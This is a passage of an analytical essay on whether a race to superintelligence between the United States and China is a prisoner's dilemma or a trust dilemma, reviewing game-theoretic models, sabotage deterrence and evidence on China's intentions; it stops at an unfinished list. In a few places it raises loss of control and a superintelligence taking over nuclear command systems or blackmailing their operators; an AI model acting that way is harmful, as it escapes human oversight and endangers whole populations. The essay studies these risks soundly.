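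Suppose two countries are each deciding whether to race to build superintelligence. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing is the dominant strategy because a country scores higher by racing whatever the other does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other races. So both race and get 1 point each, though they would have got 3 each by holding back.

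Now suppose that racing alone is dangerous enough to be worth only 2 points, and the other numbers stay the same. A country should then hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because 3 beats 2, but it should still race if it expects its rival to race, because 1 beats 0. This is called a trust dilemma or, by its older name, a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own.

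A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. The prisoner's dilemma has one, in which both sides race. The trust dilemma has a second, in which both hold back. So premise 2, read strictly, requires a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma the rivals may well race, but self-interest doesn't force them to.

### A race that nobody can leave

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the model that much later work starts from in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, in four steps:

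1. Chance gives each team a capability somewhere between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.

The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 2, the skill gap between the best and worst possible teams is worth twice what any team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

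A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The solution is simplest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. With n equally cautious teams, each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than watching a rival win. But it also adds risk in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop lowering safety when the expected gain from a further reduction equals the expected loss from the added risk, so se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en). If this exceeds 1, they choose complete safety.

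Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

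Adding teams usually increases the danger, and so does more hostility between them. But adding teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With hostility (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) increased to 5, the chance of disaster is 3 percent with two teams and about 1.3 percent with five.

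More surprisingly, making every team's capability public can make a close race more dangerous. The leader can then see how close the second team is, and it chooses the highest safety level at which that team would rather lose than take the risks needed to overtake. This level equals the lead divided by the enmity between the teams, e. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the leader picks a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. A team that knows nothing about capabilities can't tell whether the race is close, so it takes a moderate amount of care.

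This supports the common worry that competition makes teams less cautious, but it can't settle whether anyone has to race, because every team in the model keeps building until someone wins. A disaster in the model is also never worse than a hated rival's success, which is a strange assumption if disaster means human extinction.

### Adding the option to stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) changed both assumptions in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. That is a reason to examine their choice of numbers closely, though anyone can substitute other numbers.

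They model two countries, a front-runner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. Four quantities decide what happens:

- The capability gap, written ∆, is how far ahead the front-runner is. It starts at 0, when the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A country that loses safely gets 1 − W, so with W = 1 it gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be for both countries, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. It has no upper limit.
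- Technological uncertainty, σ, blurs the link between being ahead and winning.

The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced and zero if the winner paused. When both countries do the same thing, the front-runner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−∆/σ)), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. Racing against a country that has paused multiplies the racer's odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If σ is 0.1, the multiplier is about 4.5, so a country that started level and raced alone would win 82 percent of the time.

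Comparing the payoffs produces four "worlds":

- In Safe Harmony, catastrophe is so costly that both countries pause.
- In Preemption, both race, and no other outcome is stable. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it doesn't.
- In Subversion, the front-runner pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion is the least familiar case. Suppose the gap is 0.2, with σ at 0.1 and W at 1. The front-runner would win 88 percent of the time at equal pace, and 62 percent even if it paused while the laggard raced, so it can be careful and remain the favorite. The laggard can raise its chances from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the front-runner pauses. Under the model's formulas, subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Zuckerberg's American lab, with a comfortable lead, would then be right to slow down, but a weaker rival would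 have reason to race and take the risk instead.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a smaller winner's advantage and greater uncertainty both make pausing more attractive. The first result is sound. They describe the uncertainty, σ, as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but their formula doesn't capture that doubt because one country or the other always wins. In the formula, σ measures how much luck decides the winner. When luck matters more, a country gains less by racing alone, so pausing looks better.

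### A worked example

A simpler game makes the logic easier to check. Its structure follows Roussel and colleagues, but its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any paper. Two equally capable countries, A and B, each choose to race or pause. A country's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is 0.15 if the winner raced and 0 if the winner paused. If both countries make the same choice, each wins with probability 0.5. If only one races, it wins with probability 0.9.

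To find what A can expect, multiply each result by its probability and add them up. Take the case where A races alone and W is 1. A wins 90 percent of the time, and each win is worth 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × C on average. The other 10 percent of the time it loses safely and gets nothing. The total is 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or 0.765 − 0.135C. The other cases work the same way:

| What happens | A's expected payoff, W = 1 | A's expected payoff, W = 0.5 |
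|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.765 − 0.135C | 0.815 − 0.135C |
| A pauses, B races | 0.1 − 0.135C | 0.4825 − 0.135C |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.6375 − 0.15C |

When W = 1 and B pauses, A should race if 0.765 − 0.135C is greater than 0.5, which means C is below 0.265/0.135, or about 1.96. If B races instead, A should pause if 0.1 − 0.135C is greater than 0.425 − 0.15C, which means C is above 0.325/0.015, or about 21.7.

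So below 1.96 racing is dominant, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 21.7 pausing is dominant. Everything in between is a trust dilemma. Here are A's payoffs at one value of C from each range:

| What happens | C = 1 | C = 5 | C = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.630 | 0.090 | −2.610 |
| A pauses, B races | −0.035 | −0.575 | −3.275 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.325 | −3.325 |
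| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma | Pausing is dominant |

With W = 1, defeat is worth 0, so C measures how much worse catastrophe is than defeat, relative to how much worse defeat is than victory. If a government thinks living under a rival's superintelligence would be just as bad as extinction, its C is 0 and it should race. If it thinks extinction would be much worse, with a C of 5 or 10, it is in a trust dilemma.

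Halving W to 0.5 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.48 and 10.3. If W is below about 0.34, it isn't in a country's interest to race against a rival that has paused, even when C is 0.

The upper threshold is so high because pausing alone does little to prevent a catastrophe. The risk is 15 percent if both countries race, and it falls only to 13.5 percent if A pauses, because B still wins nine times in ten. A would be giving up most of its chance of winning to lower the risk by 1.5 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if the catastrophe is enormous.

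### How much to trust the numbers

None of the model's inputs is a measurement. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median forecast for extinction itself is often around 5 percent. But the surveys didn't measure how much of the danger comes from racing. The model's input should be the difference in risk between a rushed project and a careful one, so 15 percent is the right figure only if careful projects are perfectly safe. Judging whether racing raises the risk of losing control requires evidence from AI safety research.

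The 90 percent for a lone racer is a guess as well, and the results depend on it heavily. Each row of the next table changes one input and keeps the others as they were, with W at 1 unless the row changes it:

| Change | Racing is dominant below C of | Pausing is dominant above C of |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 21.7 |
| W is 0.5 | 0.48 | 10.3 |
| Racing carries a 5% risk | 7.9 | 75 |
| Racing carries a 30% risk | 0.48 | 8.3 |
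| A lone racer wins 70% of the time | 0.90 | 2.8 |

A lone racer's chance of winning depends on how long the other side pauses and how quickly it can restart. W depends on whether a short lead in AI would let one state dominate another, which is the central question in the case for racing against China. C is mostly a value judgment about how much worse extinction would be than defeat.

Roussel and colleagues also assume, in the "both pause" row, that one of the two countries still ends up with superintelligence, but gets there safely. They call this joint pause a moratorium, but with W = 1 it leaves each country with a 50 percent chance of total defeat, which is not what most people who sign petitions for a moratorium have in mind.

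If nobody built superintelligence during a joint pause, each country's payoff would be the value it places on the present world. A government that prizes its independence might set that value at 0.75, and it would then gain by racing against a paused rival only if C is below about 0.11. A government that expects superintelligence to cure most diseases might set the value at 0.2, and it would gain by racing as long as C is below about 4.2.

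*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* takes this second approach and gives the present world a value of zero. Under the post's rule, the game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the probability of doom is below the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the badness of doom. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent. If doom is nine times as bad, it is 10 percent. According to the post, how bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the threshold, because the rule concerns what a country should do when its rival has stopped.

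### Does a shared danger deter anyone?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a similar result at RAND, although their title, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, may suggest otherwise. In their model, two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace towards AGI. The first to build it gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. A country at the normal pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is less than half. If either country accelerates, both suffer an expected loss of c.

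A country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by accelerating while its rival doesn't. If that gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than c, the game is a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. With A = 1, B = 0 and x = 0.1, the gain is 0.4, so the game changes when c is 0.4. This matches the lower threshold in the worked example, where the expected cost to a lone racer reaches 0.4 when C is about 1.96.

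Their model, however, has no upper threshold of harm above which a country would hold back alone. Once one country accelerates, both suffer the full harm whatever the other does, so the other may as well accelerate too.

Tan (2025) takes this reasoning furthest in *The Suicide Region*. In finance theory, investors should usually delay when the outcome is very uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up. Tan argues that both would suffer the catastrophe no matter which of them caused it, so it cancels out when each country compares racing with waiting, and a country that waits faces the same risk of ruin with no chance of winning.

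A revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), uses two thresholds for the value of AGI. Above the lower one, each side deploys out of fear of its rival. Above the higher one, deploying is worthwhile even after subtracting the expected loss from a catastrophe. The "suicide region" lies between them, where countries race even though they expect to end up worse off. A worse catastrophe raises the higher threshold but not the lower one, so the region grows.

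Tan's argument seems to contradict Roussel and colleagues, who find that countries stop racing if the catastrophe is bad enough. In the worked example, the difference depends on what the rival does. Tan's argument fits the case where the rival is going ahead anyway. Pausing then cuts the risk only from 15 to 13.5 percent, so the harm from a catastrophe nearly cancels out when a country compares racing with pausing. But if the rival has paused, the country's own choice decides whether the risk is 13.5 percent or zero, and the harm doesn't cancel out. Tan shows that fear of catastrophe won't stop a race between countries that each take the other's racing for granted, but not that they have to take it for granted.

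Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the same trap in *The Manhattan Trap*. Suppose American leaders think that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control of it. They also see a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider just as bad as losing control. The leaders will build it, since 10 is less than 20. But the 20 percent is a guess about how China would behave if America held back. If an American halt made China more likely to halt too, and that lowered the figure to 5 percent, the same leaders should stop.

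### Playing more than once

All the games so far last a single round, but real countries can watch each other and respond. Abraham and colleagues explore this in a second model. In each round, AGI either arrives or doesn't, and the countries choose their pace again. They might agree to go at the normal pace unless either is caught accelerating, in which case both will accelerate from then on.

This can make restraint the better choice even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a country gains 0.4 by accelerating alone and loses 0.3 in a race, so that in a single round both countries would accelerate. Let AGI have a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and ignore whatever the countries earn in the meantime. A country that cheats gets a head start of one round before its rival responds. AGI has only a 10 percent chance of arriving in that round, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.04,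 which is less than the 0.3 the country loses in the permanent race that follows.

But the result depends on how quickly the rival notices. A cheater who stays hidden for five rounds has a 41 percent chance of seeing AGI arrive in that time, which raises the expected gain to 0.16. With fourteen hidden rounds, the expected gain is 0.31, and cheating is again the better choice. The Soviet bioweapons program stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. The agreement also gets harder to keep as AGI comes closer, because a short head start is then more likely to be decisive.

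Rivals are also more tempted to accelerate if doing so brings in more money before AGI arrives. Accelerating probably does, since a company can sell each new model as it finishes it.

Dasdan (2025) thinks repetition won't help at all. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, he notes that repetition sustains cooperation only if players are patient, the game has no known end and everyone can see what the others do. He argues that AI development doesn't meet these conditions. A race to a decisive technology does end, as he says, but nobody knows which round will be the last, and the calculation above already allows for that. His objection that rivals can't see what the others are doing is harder to answer.

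Repetition can also make competition worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a more recent RAND paper, starts with a game between the United States and China in which each side's dominant choice is to sabotage the other. Adding repeated rounds or preemptive strikes makes the competition fiercer. Cooperation becomes possible only once Root includes existential and systemic risks that build up over time.

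The race-or-pause models leave out sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to use it against any rival that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. (This is the Alexandr Wang who now works at Meta.) If a lone racer can expect an attack on its data centers, it is less likely to win than the worked example assumes, and racing is less tempting. But the racer might also end up in a war, which none of the payoffs above includes.

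### Whose fears, and whose interests?

Governments act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real risk. Suppose racing carries a 15 percent risk but both governments believe the risk is 2 percent. In the worked game with W = 1, each will race against a paused rival unless it thinks C is above about 21. So a moratorium could be in both countries' interests without either government knowing it.

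Roussel and colleagues argue that perceptions are changing. They cite open letters from researchers, polls of the American public and the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit on AI safety in 2023. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Their evidence shows that many people are worried, but not that any government sees the risk of catastrophe as high enough that it no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma.

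Both governments have to be worried, too, because one that doubts the danger can keep both racing even if the other is frightened. If country A puts C at 5 and country B puts it at 1, B will race whatever A does, because 1 is below the lower threshold. A knows this and races as well, because 5 is below the upper threshold.

More players make restraint harder. Suppose a player benefits from pausing only if all four of its rivals pause, and each rival pauses with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All four will pause only 41 percent of the time. Roussel and colleagues defend a two-player model by arguing that computing power and talent are highly concentrated. That is reasonable for the United States and China, but less so for companies, since several American labs are close to the frontier.

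The people who make a country's decisions also have interests that differ from the nation's. Roussel and colleagues mention that American presidents face an election every four years, which favors policies that bring quick benefits. A reader who commented on *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* raised a more personal motive, which is that superintelligence could let an aging leader live almost forever if it arrives soon enough. Such a leader might accept a risk that the country's younger citizens would refuse.

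### Both sides may want a halt and still not get one

Critics of a moratorium can reasonably reply that even if the race is a trust dilemma and both sides would prefer to stop, they may keep racing because neither can be sure the other will stop. Mutual racing is also a stable outcome, and it is the one the world is in now.

The critics are also right that stopping alone puts a country at a disadvantage. The American Enterprise Institute argued that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel and colleagues report. In the worked game with C = 5, a country whose rival races gets −0.575 if it pauses and −0.325 if it races too. If both countries halted, each would get 0.5.

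How much trust would that take? If A thinks B will pause with probability q, it can compare its expected payoffs from pausing and racing at each value of C. With W = 1, it should pause if q is above these levels:

| C | Confidence A needs that B will pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 98% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 38% |
| 10 | 14% |

So the label "trust dilemma" covers very different situations. Near the lower threshold, a country needs to be almost certain that its rival will stop, which in practice is much like a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 10, it needs only a one-in-seven chance that the rival will stop. People who think extinction would be vastly worse than defeat should therefore find cooperation easier than the critics suppose, provided the governments involved agree.

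Katzke and Futerman suggest that one side could build confidence by credibly committing to pause if the other does. In a trust dilemma, the other side would then want to pause too. A public statement might help a little, since breaking it would damage a government's reputation, but inspections would help much more.

Writers disagree about whether inspections could work. Ash, in the passage quoted on LessWrong, calls compliance with any treaty "near-impossible to enforce". Dasdan argues that nobody can separate dangerous AI work from ordinary commercial work. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian uses of AI. They are probably too optimistic. Inspectors could find a data center far more easily than they could tell what it was being used for, because the same data center can run a chatbot one week and train its successor the next.

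Inspections would also reveal how advanced each side is, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. If the agreement later collapsed, both countries would know how close the race was. Ideally, inspectors would confirm that a country had stopped without learning how far it had got, but anyone able to recognize a dangerous training run would probably learn a good deal about its progress too.

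## Is there a good case for racing against a rival country?

If nobody can agree on inspections and someone is going to build superintelligence, many Americans would rather the United States build it first. They think winning would make their country safer, which goes further than premise 2, which is only that no rival can risk stopping.

The idea has reached the top of American politics. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended building AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that President Trump has since declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

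### Why a country might want to be first

Aschenbrenner gives the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than ten years. To show what a technological lead can do, he uses the 1991 Gulf War, in which he estimates the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and months to dig in, but the ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. If research ran ten times faster, a country could build a lead of that size in two or three years.

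Aschenbrenner doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the country that loses the race. Better sensors might find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, drones the size of mice might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

He also argues that a lead would give a country time to work on safety. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months at a dangerous moment or move much of its computing power to alignment research, but with a two-month lead it could do neither. Once it was clear that America would win, it could offer to stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules. Supporters of racing also argue that alignment researchers may need advanced systems to study and to help with the work, so slowing AI down could slow safety research as well. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set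 out this argument in *Against racing to AGI*, though they reject the overall case for racing.

Zuckerberg argues on a much shorter timescale, with leads of two months and delays of one. In the essay Meta published, he writes that falling behind in AI would "almost certainly" be a bigger national security problem than any specific issue in developing it. He doesn't explain how he compared the two, and the issues he discusses include humanity losing control of AI.

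In arguing against delay, he also confuses releasing a model with developing one. While officials examine a finished model for a month, the lab can go on training the next one. If every American model came out a month late, the American lead in released products would shrink by one month in total, not by another month with each new model. The lab would also lose sales and get less feedback from users, which matters but is far less serious than China overtaking the United States.

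Political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a more unusual argument for speed in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a volume commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, others can't tell whether it plans to attack, and they arm in turn. Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when everyone suspects it is coming but nobody knows how close anyone else is. A quicker arrival would shorten that period. AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid wars that start by mistake.

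Kreps's argument depends more on openness than on speed. She assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of training runs. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret could suffer for it. A race increases this risk because it gives each side more to gain from hiding its progress. Her historical example doesn't help her much either. The crises she cites, over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, all happened after the atomic bomb had arrived. The bomb didn't end the uncertainty, and two nuclear powers went on misjudging each other for years.

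### How big a lead, and for how long?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody won a race for electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Alexander says much the same of cars and computers. The atomic bomb was different, because a country without it had nothing comparable, whereas a country without stealth bombers just had planes that were easier to spot. He expects AI to be more like the stealth bomber.

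Alexander allows one exception, a "fast takeoff", in which AI improves itself so quickly that a country six months behind could be hopelessly outclassed overnight. But the developers would have no time to find and fix faults in a system changing that fast, so they would probably lose control of it. He concludes that there is little need to win if AI is an ordinary technology, and that anyone who thinks winning would be decisive should worry most about alignment.

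This leaves out the cases in between. Britain's industrial lead over China grew over decades, yet it was enough to win the First Opium War in 1842. If AI made research ten times faster, a gap like that could open in a few years, without an overnight takeoff. But at that rate, Zuckerberg's two months would equal less than two years of ordinary military progress. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could still be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, but that is the case in which Alexander expects the winner to lose control.

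Even a long lead doesn't guarantee dominance. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years, twice as long as the lead Aschenbrenner hopes for. In that time the Soviet Union still tightened its control over Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. But America had few bombs at first and didn't want another war, so this example doesn't show what a ruthless government could have done with a larger arsenal.

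China might also catch up by copying. Zuckerberg says rivals absorb innovations within months. Aschenbrenner thinks someone could pass on the key algorithms in an hour-long call, and that China could easily infiltrate American labs with the security they had in 2024. If China stole a finished model, it wouldn't have to train one. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, agrees in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that leading companies are far from ready to keep out a determined government. He expects computing power to be the main constraint on other states. With a tenth of America's chips, for example, China could run roughly a tenth as many copies of a stolen model.

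So security and chip controls may protect a lead better than speed does. Speed can even shorten the lead. Suppose America is 12 months ahead and both countries then double their pace. China will need only 6 months to reach America's current position. Both countries will get to superintelligence sooner, and America will have half as much time to "cash in" for safety. Racing lengthens the lead only if China can't speed up to match.

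Nuclear deterrence is the largest obstacle to a decisive advantage. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in the same volume that even a state with far better technology could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, because the defender needs to deliver only a few bombs. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, move its weapons at random, or smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities in advance. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and thousands of things would have to go right the first time.

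An attack meant to disarm China would have to be extremely reliable. China has roughly 600 nuclear warheads. If the attack had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each one, six would survive on average, and the chance of destroying them all would be about 1 in 400. A missile shield that stopped 99 percent of the surviving warheads would cut the chance of even one getting through to about 6 percent. Few presidents would accept a 6 percent risk of losing a city when they could leave China alone, but a few more improvements would make that risk much less frightening.

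Warheads might not fail independently, either, because a superintelligence that took over China's command system could disable hundreds at once. Fearon proposes isolating the system, but admits he has no answer to an AI that could blackmail or brainwash the people who run it. Rendall and colleagues add that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Fearon is persuasive about AI that resembles a very good research institute, but less so about full superintelligence. His argument also applies only to countries that have nuclear weapons or a reliable ally with them.

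### What a race might provoke

Aschenbrenner argues that the winner of the race could disarm everyone else. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument and ask how China would respond. If American leaders are right to see a Chinese superintelligence as a threat to their country's survival, then Chinese leaders are right to see an American one the same way, and they would have reason to stop it by force. They would have to act early, because once the US had superintelligence they would have no deterrent left. The core of the "Manhattan Trap" is that the belief used to justify racing, that the winner could disarm its rivals, also gives those rivals a reason to attack.

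Katzke and Futerman find only three situations in which America could race without a serious risk of war:

- China hasn't noticed what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing, and America has much less reason to hurry.
- America keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because the project would need enormous data centers, a great deal of electricity and thousands of staff.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and America has no spare time for safety.

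Spying creates a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can get into American labs, China keeps up, and America gains little by racing. If they can't, China may decide it has to attack.

Katzke and Futerman apply the same reasoning to loss of control. A decisive lead probably requires AI to improve very fast, which leaves little time to test each new system. A system able to defeat every rival army would also be the worst one to lose control of. If the developers did keep control, they could presumably use a system that can overpower China to overpower Congress too, so racing to protect democracy might end up destroying it.

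The trap argument is well constructed and explains why a race could lead to war, but the likelihood of war is harder to estimate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly used military force. But players in a game have already accepted its premise, and real leaders might not. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war: politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy the program, and neither country is likely to start a war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing.

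History mostly supports the doubters. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. None of the countries bombed had a nuclear weapon, and no government has bombed a nuclear-armed rival to halt a weapons program. But no rival's program has yet threatened to make nuclear weapons useless, and Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

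Leaders who ignore superintelligence today might consider attacking a rival's project once it appears to be pulling ahead. To use made-up numbers, suppose Chinese leaders think an American project has a 40 percent chance of giving America lasting dominance. Bombing the data centers would cut this to 25 percent but carry a 20 percent risk of nuclear war. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they should hold back, because the attack adds 20 percentage points of danger and removes 15. But if the project has an 80 percent chance of success and bombing would cut that to 50, the attack removes 30 points for the same risk of war, making it the better choice by their reckoning.

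That is also when Aschenbrenner would offer China his deal. He warns that everyone will have strong incentives to strike first, but his solution requires China to believe that a country about to become all-powerful will keep its promise not to interfere, even though no other country could punish it for breaking that promise. America might reassure China by giving it some lasting control over the technology, but it would then be sharing what it had raced to win.

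War could also start without a deliberate attack on a data center. Rendall and colleagues note that governments can count missiles but not AI capability, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and might tempt a weaker nuclear power to let a machine make launch decisions. Most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. Aschenbrenner compares this to most of the world's uranium being in Berlin in 1960.

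Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want the threat of sabotage to keep every country from seeking sole control of superintelligence. Under their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would start with spying and covert interference, then turn to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centers as a last resort. The three think such a standoff already exists. To keep it under control, they want governments to spell out the steps of escalation in advance and build data centers far from cities.

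The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weaker than the name suggests. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate for an attack that everyone can see, whereas a saboteur has to act before superintelligence exists, based on a guess about how close the rival is. It could start a needless conflict by acting too early or lose by waiting too long. The sabotage may also fail, because a lab can keep copies of its models and spread its computing across many sites.

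In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND lists three ways a country can discourage an attack on its AI program: protect the program, threaten to retaliate, or reassure the rival. Hiding and fortifying data centers may make a country safer, but it also removes the vulnerability that the scheme of Hendrycks and his co-authors depends on. Threatening retaliation is hard when the attack is covert and the target can't be sure who carried it out. Brundage prefers to reserve threats for countries that break agreed safety standards. Countries would then at least know what not to do, but they would have to agree on the standards first.

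Threats of sabotage count against racing if they work as deterrents, but if they don't, someone may find that out by carrying out a threat. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Is China racing?

All this assumes that China also wants to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see no sign of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who attributes claims of a Chinese drive for superintelligence almost entirely to people linked to the United States. Much of the lobbying for a race comes from technology companies that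 would benefit from looser rules.

But Chinese companies have announced the same goal as American ones. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was now a certainty and that the ultimate aim was superintelligence. He said AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself by learning directly from the world. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on computing and AI over three years, and Wu said it would spend more. Liang Wenfeng, who founded the Chinese lab DeepSeek, has also named AGI as his goal. Rendall and colleagues cite a news report about Chinese talk of superintelligence, but only in a footnote, and they don't discuss what Alibaba's plan would mean for their conclusion.

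Wu was selling cloud computing when he gave his speech, so it deserves the same suspicion as Zuckerberg's essay and about the same weight. If ambitious chief executives and expensive data centers show that America is racing, then China is racing too, on a smaller budget. But if a race requires a secret government program with a single goal, there is no public evidence that either country is racing.

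The Chinese government seems to have priorities other than racing to superintelligence. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is mainly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services, and it sets targets for how widely people use AI by 2027 and 2030. That year, Chinese regulators also reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying some of Nvidia's chips, to encourage them to use domestic ones. A government that believed superintelligence was two years away and would decide everything would probably have bought every chip it could get. But a government that expected a longer contest, and feared that America would cut off supplies, might also tell its companies to use domestic chips.

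American policy hasn't been consistent either. The US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls and has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that the winner will rule the loser. In September 2026, the US and Chinese governments also agreed to hold talks on AI.

Zuckerberg writes that countries like China are adding at least a gigawatt of nuclear capacity "every other week". At that pace, China would add about 26 gigawatts a year. It has taken more than thirty years to build its present fleet of about 60 gigawatts, so the figure is far too high for China. Aschenbrenner makes a better-supported claim, that over about a decade China added roughly as much generating capacity of all kinds as the United States has in total. This shows that China could power a race, but an industrial country has many other uses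 for electricity.

The public evidence supports the view that some Chinese companies want superintelligence and that their government hasn't made it a national priority. It doesn't rule out a secret government project, which can stay hidden for a long time, as the Soviet bioweapons program did.

Aschenbrenner might accept most of that. In 2024 he wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party woke up to AGI, not about a race already under way. He mainly disagrees with Rendall and colleagues about what would push China into a race. They fear that American talk of a race will do it, while he thinks rapid progress and enormous profits will, whatever Americans say.

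There is some evidence that both AI progress itself and American policy have spurred China on. After AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Many observers credit AlphaGo with spurring China on, though nobody in Washington had declared a race. American chip controls also gave China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. Americans can't hide their progress, but they can decide whether to present it as a bid for dominance.

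### When racing would be the better choice

A strong case for an American race would need all of these to be true:

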